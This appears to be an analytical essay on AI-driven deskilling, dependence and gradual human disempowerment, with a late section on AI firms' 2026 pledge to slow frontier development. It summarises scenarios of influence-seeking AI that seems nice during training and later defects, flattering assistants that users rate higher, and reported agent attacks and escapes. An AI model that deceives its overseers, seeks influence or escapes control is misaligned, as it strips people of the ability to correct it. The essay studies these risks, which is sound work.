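|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not solve the easier problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass with the assistant's help, so this removed 43 people from the unaided group and only 6 from the AI group. When they screened everyone beforehand in an improved version, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The decline was concentrated among the 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers. People who had asked for hints did about as well as those without AI.

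These experiments partly measure missed practice rather than lost ability, because the groups without AI spent the whole session working things out themselves. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect would last until the next day or whether daily use would strengthen it.

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the evidence on AI in education. Of the 1,686 papers they collected, 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Students were more likely to learn when AI explained material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. They found no evidence yet on whether gains last in the long term.

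One study in the review looked at students in a more ordinary setting than a laboratory. After ChatGPT appeared, students on an American mathematics platform spent less time practicing text problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. In supervised tests, they did worse on the text problems relative to the graph problems. This result is more worrying than a decline among people whom researchers had encouraged to use AI, because nobody had told these students to use it.

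Most data on AI use could not reveal a fall in the number of people learning a skill, so such a fall could go unnoticed for years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that companies' usage records cover millions of people but show only how they apply the skills they already have, while controlled trials can measure learning but only on a small scale.

All this evidence concerns particular skills: finding adenomas, solving equations and understanding one software library. None of it shows a company, let alone a society, that cannot run itself. The evidence supports step 8 of the 2023 argument, that skills fade when people stop using them, but only for some skills and some ways of using AI.

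### How a company stops training its successors

Working knowledge usually passes from experienced staff to newcomers. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers about how AI had changed this. In 12 of 13 accounts, the juniors had stopped asking senior colleagues how to write something or which tool to choose, because AI answered those questions. They still asked about business rules, project conventions and system design, which were the most valuable questions because only people at the company know the answers. But most of the juniors thought they now learned less deeply, and seniors who hear fewer simple questions have fewer chances to notice what a newcomer does not understand.

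A greater danger is that the company hires no newcomers. Suppose a trainee costs 50 in pay and in colleagues' time, and does simple work worth 20 while learning. Once trained, she will be worth 80 to whoever employs her, but half of all trainees leave for a competitor, so the company can expect a return of 40, which still exceeds its net cost of 30. If AI can do the simple work for almost nothing, the net cost rises to 50 and the company stops training, although the industry as a whole would still gain 30 from each trainee.

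Competition, as well as convenience, contributes to the loss of skill. Training is a collective action problem because each firm would like its rivals to train future experts. The weak hiring of young workers in occupations exposed to AI is what we would expect as a result, though it may have other causes.

### Why dependence becomes hard to reverse

Suppose that going back to human work would cost a company 10 today, and that the cost rises by 20% a year as former staff forget their skills, retire or change careers. It would be about 21 after four years and 43 after eight. If the AI turns out to do harm worth 30, going back makes sense in year 4 but not in year 8, because the cost passes 30 just after the sixth year. The company can pass that point without ever deciding to keep the AI for good, just by putting the decision off a year at a time. In year 4, waiting another year adds only about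 4 to the cost.

This result assumes that the harm stays the same. If the harm also grew by 20% a year, going back would always be worthwhile. The cost of going back also cannot exceed the cost of training people from scratch. If that training costs 60, a harm of 100 justifies going back in any year. Rising costs are therefore more likely to keep people in moderately harmful arrangements than in severely harmful ones.

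Dependence on an AI system is dangerous when people would need longer to learn to replace it than they can manage without it. If the AI running a town's water plant fails, for example, the town will pay almost anything for clean water, but money will not help it through the first week if new operators need two years of training.

Relearning a lost skill can be slow and expensive. In the 2000s the American government needed more Fogbank, a secret material, for a nuclear weapons programme. It had last made Fogbank in the 1980s and had kept few records, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Relearning the process took years, delayed the programme by about a year and added nearly $70 million to its cost. Engineers discovered that the old process had worked because of an impurity whose importance the original workers had not known. The government recovered the knowledge, but it had money,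 time, some surviving veterans of the original work and no immediate need for the material.

Individuals may also find it increasingly hard to give up AI. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who are used to getting answers in seconds come to find unaided work slower and more tiresome, so each use of AI makes the next more tempting. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, people would resist going back to unaided work even if they could still do it, and a company that was alone in asking them to go back would also have to compete with rivals that still used AI.

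### Calculators and new skills

Pocket calculators caused similar fears, but Aimee Ellington's 2003 analysis of 54 studies found that pupils who used them in lessons did not become worse at working by hand. Adults who cannot do long division also seem to manage well.

Liu and colleagues answer that some skills matter because other skills depend on them. A child who never understands fractions will struggle with algebra, even if no adult job requires adding fractions on paper. A calculator's user also still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a pupil can give a chatbot the whole problem. Depending on calculators is also less risky, because they are cheap, work without a network and come from many makers, so a problem with one supplier or software update would not affect them all. The comparison with calculators is reassuring for routine skills that no other skills depend on, but much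 less so for judgement.

A related reply is that people gain new skills as they lose old ones. Shen and Tamkin give the example of bookkeepers, who could work on tax strategy once accounting software did their calculations. According to *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of software engineers, people who program with AI read less documentation and learn fewer programming languages, or learn them more superficially. Instead, they get better at designing software and directing AI agents. This is surely a good trade for many of them.

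Skill at directing AI protects less against dependence, because it is no use to someone who has to work without AI. It may also depend on knowing how to do the work oneself. The same survey found that engineers now do less of the work of breaking problems into parts, but its researchers do not know whether that ability matters for directing AI well. Experienced engineers can direct AI using knowledge they gained before it existed, much as Bainbridge's first operators could rescue a plant they had once run by hand.

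### Drills and people in reserve

Aviation offers a practical remedy for loss of skill. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, American regulators have repeatedly told airlines that pilots must keep up their manual flying and check what the automation is doing. International guidelines also recommend regular manual practice. Surgeons can practise on simulators, and in one small trial described in *Surgery and technical skill decay*, novices trained on a simulator showed no loss of skill when they operated on a live pig five months later.

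Skills fade at very different speeds, so some need more frequent drills than others. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while the ability to insert a dialysis catheter holds up for a year. If two days of practice a year were enough for most jobs, they would take up less than 1% of working time. A company in a close race might still skip them, since the benefit may never appear. Drills don't put an airline at a disadvantage, because the regulator requires its competitors to run them too.

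Bainbridge noticed that when machines are reliable, people rarely have to step in, so they learn less from ordinary work. The most reliable systems may therefore require the most spending on training. Managers are likely to cut that training instead, because the failure it prepares people for never seems to happen.

Drills also work better in a cockpit than in an office, because the two pilots an airliner needs are already on board. A shop that has replaced 50 refund reviewers with one can keep that person well practiced, but she cannot review 4,000 claims a day. A company in this position needs reserve staff as well as drills, or a plan for doing only the most urgent work. A waterworks could keep enough trained staff to supply safe water at a reduced rate. This would cost far less than keeping everyone, and the staff who stayed could teach others.

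### Whether a life of leisure would be a loss

Some philosophers doubt that dependence would be bad. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher argued that people should welcome being displaced from work and could find meaning in games and other pursuits chosen for their own sake. Pensioners already depend on the work of younger people, and few people think this makes their lives worthless. Much paid work is dull or harmful to health, and those who do it might reasonably object to being told they need it to flourish.

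This reply also challenges the claim that people will stop learning. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still study the game, using computers to learn. The 2023 paper compares an enfeebled humanity to the film *WALL-E*, but the film ends with a pampered ship's captain who becomes curious about Earth, learns about it by questioning the ship's computer, and switches off the autopilot.

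People would not keep up every skill for pleasure, though. They learn chess because it is fun, but few would study sewage treatment or banking regulation for the same reason. A society that relied on enthusiasts could lose the ability to work out why its water was dirty, even if it still had superb musicians.

Danaher's reply answers the complaint about flourishing much better than the complaint about control. A rich man whose servants do everything for him still has control, because he can tell when dinner is bad and hire another cook. People who cannot judge the work AI does for them, and have nobody to replace it, are comfortable only as long as it works well. A leisured society could reduce that risk by paying some people to keep learning the dull subjects, as countries pay soldiers in peacetime.

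## The argument compared with gradual disempowerment

A society could pay people to keep learning sewage treatment and banking regulation and still lose control of both if its companies and government no longer had any reason to do what people want. The 2023 argument doesn't address why they have one now. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors built their 2025 account of gradual disempowerment on that question. Two earlier writers had also described people losing control of an automated economy, and neither account depended on a loss of skill.

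### Christiano and Critch

In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, published the blog post *What failure looks like*. It describes two failures he expected if developers could not make AI *aligned*, meaning that it tries to do what they intend. He thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which one malicious AI takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong.

In Christiano's slower scenario, which he called "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, while the goals they can't measure fall behind. Suppose a police force uses AI to reduce complaints. At first it may prevent crimes, but later it may find it easier to hide its failures or discourage victims from complaining. Companies could similarly come to profit by manipulating customers, and legislators could pass laws that only seem to solve problems. People correct some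 of this until the job becomes too complex for human reasoning. Then they automate the correction too, and give it a measurable goal. Meanwhile people are getting richer, so even the well-informed disagree about whether anything is wrong.

The faster failure begins in training. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that seeks influence would score well because good performance would help it gain influence. If developers favour systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy. The systems remain useful while society comes to depend on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed together. Then, during a war or a natural disaster, they stop cooperating. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, and he thought any precise story of catastrophe was unlikely to come true.

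*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave competition a larger role. In his story, rival companies sell software that advises managers and then does most of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms, in construction, materials and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. By the time people realize that this "production web" isn't serving their interests, they depend on it for basic needs and can't stop it. It eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen they need to survive.

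Critch then retold the story with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up with the firms, and countries with strict rules loosen them or lose importance. Every version ends the same way. He compared this to a group walking to a restaurant, which gets there even if the leader changes or somebody briefly wanders off. Fixing or closing one company would therefore not be enough to change the outcome. He considered the race to the bottom on safety, which Armstrong and colleagues modeled in 2013, a process of the same kind.

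However, extinction in the production web depends not only on competition but also on Critch's assumption that the firms' real objectives are opaque products of training, which nobody chose. A firm that served its shareholders faithfully would also automate everything and trade with the web, but its shareholders would not want it to use up the oxygen. Such firms might each still do a little damage to air and water, but that is an ordinary externality, which governments could deal with as long as they could still enforce their laws.

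### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked what keeps institutions useful to people in the first place. They published the paper in January 2025, and an eleven-page version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared that year at ICML, a leading conference on machine learning. Gradual disempowerment is their name for a process in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. They argue in six steps:

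1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep it so partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. AI removes the need for that labour and thought, which weakens deliberate control too.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI pursues the rewards more effectively than people did.
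5. Losing influence over one system makes it harder to correct the others.
6. If all of them drift at once, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on step 2. A factory owner who doesn't care about his workers still has to pay them enough to come to work. They spend the money on things they want, so other firms make those things. Every advanced economy so far has had this constraint, so it is easy to overlook.

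In the economy, people first lose their wages and then their influence as customers. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't get what they need to live.

Culture has had a similar constraint. Beliefs that ruined a group could not spread for long, because people had to stay alive and productive to pass them on. If AI systems write the books and songs and keep people company, ideas can spread even when they are bad for the people who hold them.

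Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and they risk tax evasion, strikes and mutiny if they treat these people badly enough. But AI could do the officials' and soldiers' work, and AI companies could pay the taxes.

People usually use one of these systems to correct another. For example, legislators restrain companies, and public opinion restrains legislators. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that profit on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they can replace more people and have more to spend.

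*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is the effect that recommendation algorithms have already had on politics, which is disputed. When Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 American election, their political attitudes hardly changed.

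### A state that lives off AI companies

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that gets its revenue from AI to a *rentier state*, which relies on oil or another resource instead of taxing its citizens' work. To illustrate how the incentives change, suppose a government raises 100 a year, 70 of it from taxes on wages, and spends 10 on schools and clinics. Without them, workers would earn a fifth less and pay 14 less in tax, so the government gains 4 by running them, even if no minister cares about the people who use them.

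Now suppose that AI has replaced most workers. Taxes on wages bring in 10, and taxes on five equal AI companies bring in 90. The schools and clinics still cost 10, but closing them would lose the government only 2 in tax, so keeping them open costs it a net 8 a year. Citizens also have less leverage over the government. A general strike used to put 70 of the revenue at risk and now puts only 10 at risk, less than the 18 the government would lose if one AI company moved abroad.

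In the 2023 argument, the source of the revenue does not matter. The danger is that the five companies' accounts become too complex and change too quickly for human tax inspectors, so the tax office lets AI assess them. Inspectors stop learning the work, and eventually nobody could collect the 90 without AI. The government could prevent this by training inspectors and running regular drills, as airlines do with pilots.

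In the 2025 account, even if inspectors collected all the tax owed, the government would still have more reason to please five companies than to educate its citizens. The companies could also fund campaigns against taxes on AI, which, if successful, would leave less money for everyone else. Conversely, a state that still relied on taxing wages but had handed its tax office to AI would have a serious problem of dependence on AI, but it would need its citizens as much as ever.

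These figures leave out elections, through which voters can insist on schools that lose money. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and its citizens still benefit from the oil and control their government. The Gulf monarchies give citizens generous benefits but little say. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross (2001) found that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), who tracked countries over long periods, found no sign that oil makes countries less democratic. Revenue that doesn't depend on citizens is therefore dangerous mainly where institutions are weak. However, even an oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so the record of oil states may understate the danger in a state that needed neither.

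### The four accounts compared

| | Christiano (2019) | Critch (2021) | Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) | Kulveit and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What drives the process | Pursuit of measurable goals, then influence-seeking AI | Competition to produce more | Competition, then convenience | Competition to replace people, after which institutions no longer need them |
| Must the AI be misaligned? | Yes | Largely, though Critch stresses competition | Not for dependence, but yes for the violent ending of the story | No, according to its authors |
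| Must people lose skills? | No, AI outperforms them | No | Yes | No |
| Institutions covered | Companies, police, legislatures, armies | Companies, with banks and regulators | Companies, with armies treated separately | Economy, culture and state |
| What makes it permanent | Automated systems resist or outwit correction | People depend on well-defended firms | Lost know-how, dependence, rights for AI | No system can still correct the others |

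Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano's post, a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell, and Hendrycks's article on natural selection. They don't cite *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, so they may not have drawn on it, although the two papers are similar. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes their thesis as a further development of Christiano's "whimper" scenario.

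Much of the gradual disempowerment thesis was already in the 2023 overview, including the idea that competition pushes people to delegate to AI step by step, so that they lose control without a coup. But Hendrycks and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that somebody would provide for the unemployed, and asked whether those people would be helpless. Kulveit and colleagues ask why anybody would keep providing for them. The overview also doesn't explain how losing influence in one area could lead to losing it in another, for example how people who had lost their place in the economy might also lose their influence over the government.

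The overview explains more clearly why disempowerment could be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. Kulveit and colleagues explain the loss of influence well, but institutions that ignore people might later be forced to respond to them. That would be harder if people had lost the necessary know-how. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) combines the two accounts in a sequence where institutions come to see human deliberation as a costly delay and delegate more, people's abilities decline, and then nobody can contest what the AI does. This is plausible but not inevitable, since people can sometimes relearn what they have forgotten.

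### People would still own things and vote

Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes with replies from several of the paper's authors, contains the most detailed criticism. Davidson accepts that people will lose their wages, but argues that somebody will still own the AI companies, data centres and land. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they earn wages, competition should push those wages down towards the cost of running the systems, because they are easy to copy, and governments can tax the rest. AI could also invest people's money for them. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated, but thinks people as a whole would keep their money and, through it, their influence over culture.

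Kulveit replied that this arrangement depends on the state, which must enforce property rights and collect the taxes. A co-author added that a pensioner who loses her pension may starve because, unlike a worker who loses her savings, she can't earn a living. In a world without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and their income would be protected by a state that no longer needed them.

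The co-author also pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. This reply is weaker because, as a commenter noted, such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they help well-connected humans rather than machines.

Davidson therefore seems right that the case for most people losing power is stronger than the case for everyone losing it. He sees no convincing way for heads of government and AI executives to lose control unless their AI is misaligned. Whether a few thousand owners are still in charge may make little difference to somebody with no wages, no shares and a vote that politicians can ignore. But it affects what people should do, because those owners could change course if they wanted to.

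Whether they would keep control depends on whether formal power continues to bring real power. Kulveit's counterexample is the British monarch. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs and descends from officials who collected customs for medieval kings, but the king can no longer spend the money. A commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. On that reading, the monarchy's loss of power resembles a violent AI takeover more than gradual disempowerment.

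The same commenter thought persuasion was a closer parallel. The French court read Voltaire even though he undermined it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. AI might similarly persuade people to give up power. But wit would no longer be scarce, so even if supporters of human control paid for only 1% of the content, that 1% might be just as entertaining as the rest.

### AI could warn people about the drift

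Aligned AI might prevent gradual disempowerment by warning people that they are heading toward it. Davidson imagines the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies, each with a truthful and extremely capable assistant. They would know they were about to lose control, would want to keep it, and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

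The authors replied that leaders already have access to good advisers and often choose bad ones. They added that a well-advised leader might knowingly accept a bad bargain for humanity, such as a hundred years of wealth and power before his AI takes over. Much also depends on whose wishes the government's AI follows. Officials may end up approving whatever it proposes if it serves the state as an institution, and if it serves the president personally, the country has become something like a dictatorship.

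While trying to build the best case for the thesis, Davidson found another problem with AI advisers. Truthful AI might tell customers that their habits are harmful and embarrass the company that sells it, so companies might sell more flattering AI instead. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence that the market could work this way. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for distortion, and users rated conversations higher when that potential was greater. The ratings don't show that anybody was harmed, or that people would choose flattery over truth when their money or power was at stake.

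One co-author said his main worry was that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI. Competition could then keep people from using safe systems even after somebody had invented them. The 2023 paper describes a similar race to the bottom but treats neglect of safety and loss of control as separate dangers. In the co-author's scenario, neglect of safety removes the advisers who might have prevented the loss of control.

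A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* suggested that *corrigible* AI, which lets its user correct it and acts as an extension of that user, would address the problem. Such an AI would help someone who wanted to stop, but it would also help a manager who wanted to replace his staff before a competitor did, so corrigibility alone cannot solve a collective action problem.

### There would be time to correct mistakes

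Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment is less urgent than a coup by an AI or by people using one. A coup might be over before anybody could respond, whereas people will understand gradual disempowerment better once it begins and will have better AI to help them. He also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would be researching the problem for years. If they were trustworthy enough to make progress, they would soon solve it. Otherwise, the danger would be the more familiar one of AI that seeks power.

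Extra time helps only if people can still use it, and their power to respond shrinks as the evidence of harm grows. In the tax example, citizens have the most power at the start, when a strike puts 70 of the revenue at risk, but they have little to complain about because their schools are still open. By the time the schools close, a strike puts only 10 at risk. Citizens could avoid this by acting early, for example by writing a right to education or to a share of AI profits into the constitution, but they would have to do so before most of them felt the need.

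Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people won't be so passive. A philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. New technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and industrial action by Hollywood writers. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organizing. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

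He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because countries differ. The European Union, which protects workers more strongly, might cope better than the United States, and China's government could choose to slow deployment.

These are good reasons to expect a more uneven process, but the examples of resistance support the thesis as much as they weaken it. By Jedlička's own account, the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 by withholding work that the studios still needed, so resistance has its best chance before AI can do the work. As for differences between countries, Christiano had expected some states to slow down and then fall behind economically and militarily. Falling behind would put pressure on the EU, but a country could still accept slower growth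 to keep control.

### Losing power might not be a bad thing

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, asked whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Economic growth has often reduced some group's relative power. The Industrial Revolution weakened the aristocracy, for example, and few people regret that.

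The comparison with aristocrats who lost power works best for relative disempowerment. Aristocrats lost their privileges but kept their legal rights, and they lived in countries whose economies still ran on human work and whose governments increasingly answered to human voters. People who lost influence to AI would have no such assurance that humans would still be useful.

Davidson makes a more modest version of the point, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to wiser, aligned AI could give them more of what they want. He compares leaving important decisions to people in such a world with leaving them to a ten-year-old. This is a fair objection to treating all delegation as a loss, as long as people can still judge the work and replace whoever does it, as the rich man can with his cook.

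### Research since 2025

A commenter on the forum LessWrong said that *Gradual Disempowerment* had a few concrete cases, such as rentier states, but needed more concrete scenarios and evidence. The criticism still largely holds. *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, written by one of the paper's authors a few months later, lists possible studies and says a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours, which suggests how little anybody had done. The author also wanted developers to aim for AI that complements workers instead of replacing them. A reader of the LessWrong version doubted that this would help for long, since full automation would presumably follow anyway. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, calls the problem potentially very important but reports disagreement about how serious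 it is and uncertainty about what anyone could do.

*Who's in Charge?* adds a mechanism that could start before AI replaces anyone completely. People will probably compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If the humans in those teams let the AI's judgements replace their own, and the teams still outperform people working without AI, then more and more important work will reflect values that nobody on the team would have chosen.

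Researchers could test the thesis by tracking what share of public revenue depends on people's work. If that share stayed high while AI took over more tasks, AI would not be removing the state's need for its citizens as quickly as step 3 implies. If the share fell sharply in several democracies and their governments kept paying for schools and clinics, step 2 would be in doubt, because voting would have protected people even though the state depended less on their work.

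## Attempts to slow the race through agreement and law

Governments do not have to wait for such studies before they try to change companies' incentives. Hendrycks and colleagues made six proposals for reducing the dangers of AI races, and four of them would affect how companies treat safety or delegation:

| Proposal | What would change | Step it would break |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Companies could not sell AI without certain safety measures | Step 2, careful firms fall behind |
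| Human oversight | People would make or check important decisions | Step 7, people delegate more decisions |
| International coordination | Countries would hold their developers to similar standards | Step 2, where the less careful rival is abroad |
| Public control | Countries might build advanced AI together, as they share the physics laboratory CERN | Step 1, rivalry rewards speed |

Safety regulation works by making precautions compulsory for everyone. If the law barred both pizza shops from promising delivery in under forty minutes, neither would lose customers by letting its riders drive carefully. Hendrycks and colleagues want regulators to act before a catastrophe. They also want rules that favor companies with higher safety standards, rather than those with more money and better lawyers.

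One argument for human oversight is that AI often gives reasonable results but not highly reliable ones, so people should double-check decisions that cannot be undone. This argument weakens as AI improves, yet people are most likely to become dependent on systems that work well. A rule that only requires a person's approval would also achieve little if that person accepts whatever the AI recommends, as many of the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did.

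None of the four proposals would stop AI from undercutting human labour (step 4) or protect firms that refuse AI from losing business (step 5). A public developer would have no commercial rival to beat, but it could still supply the AI that lets one clothing maker undercut another. A tax on automation would affect both steps, but the paper does not propose one.

### Four companies agree to slow down

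On 12 September 2026 the heads of competing AI companies publicly agreed that they should slow down. That morning Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on frontier developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

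Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Under his three-part plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, but did not propose to halt training.

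Three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, according to the timeline in Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Their specific promises were much thinner than their agreement:

| Company | Public response | Specific promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei's essay | Admit outside evaluators |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Musk: "Dario is right" | None in his reply |
| OpenAI | Altman: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Admit outside evaluators too |
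| Google DeepMind | Hassabis: "the direction is correct" | None in his reply |

Nobody named a maximum speed or a penalty for exceeding it. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

The evaluators were the most concrete part of the plan. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Their checks could protect the precautions that customers and rivals cannot see, which are the ones competition threatens most.

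Evaluators can have bad incentives. New York garages that tested vehicle emissions were more lenient when they had more competitors, and an AI developer that chooses its own evaluator could likewise look for a lenient one. Anthropic has proposed a law to address this. According to The Decoder, it would require developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep developers from picking the most lenient.

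### The next twelve weeks

Anthropic went further than its September promise. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord had since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*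 (2026), staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

The delay was at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

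Anthropic's second measure was much weaker than what Amodei wanted from the industry. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He recommended that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, ridicules the shorter wait. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing control of its AI, so six waits of 14 days would postpone that moment by 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. Both figures overstate the delay, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop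 regardless of what its rivals do.

Meanwhile, companies continued to release new models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its announcement, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and Astra second that month. Meta, which was not one of the four companies, had introduced its Muse Wonder models in October. Nobody had promised to stop releasing models, and the companies had probably done much of the work before September. A slowdown in training would affect products only months later.

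### Capture, China, investors and distrust

The venture capitalist David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Berkowitz reports that if they did not, Sacks would see their statements as an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which companies shape the rules for their own benefit. Anthropic's delay partly meets this challenge, because it slowed the company without binding any competitor.

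Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that unregulated competition is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" but objects to letting the industry police itself. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a rule that preserves the current ranking. The rule may still be right, but that interest is a reason to have someone else write it.

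No Chinese developer had joined such an agreement. Amodei acknowledged that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones. If that lead were six months, a six-week delay would use up about a quarter of it, and a year's delay would exceed it. He therefore wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could lengthen the lead. He also proposes talks with China, starting with a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder to agree on.

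Investors are another source of pressure. The Straits Times suggests that the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 reflects the need to keep up with competitors and satisfy shareholders. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the essay. They rose about 8% to $98.85 on the morning Amodei disclosed the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but investors did not visibly punish the company for waiting.

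Voters' fear of AI gave politicians a reason to act before the November elections and gave companies a reason to promise restraint before politicians imposed it. But people who want AI to slow down may not trust the companies to decide how. Nick Rowley, a lawyer who sued the four companies over their statements, said that "private self-serving agreements" between them could leave AI out of control.

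### Whether one company's restraint slowed the others

In the 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its competitors to slow down. Events that autumn fit this prediction only loosely. OpenAI promised to copy Anthropic's evaluators, but its two known training pauses had other causes. The first came before Amodei's essay, and the second followed another escape by one of its agents.

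Anthropic's delay could hardly have influenced anyone while it was secret, because rivals who assumed that Anthropic was training on schedule had no reason to relax. Anthropic was due to start pretraining in November and did not announce the delay until the last day of that month, so by early December rivals had known about it for less than a week.

Anthropic's restraint is also weaker than the commitment in the model, because the company can abandon it. Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment, and in February Anthropic had dropped its earlier promise to pause. The events of the autumn are therefore a poor test of the theory. A better test would be whether a rival lengthened its own schedule after Anthropic's announcement, without an accident to explain the change.

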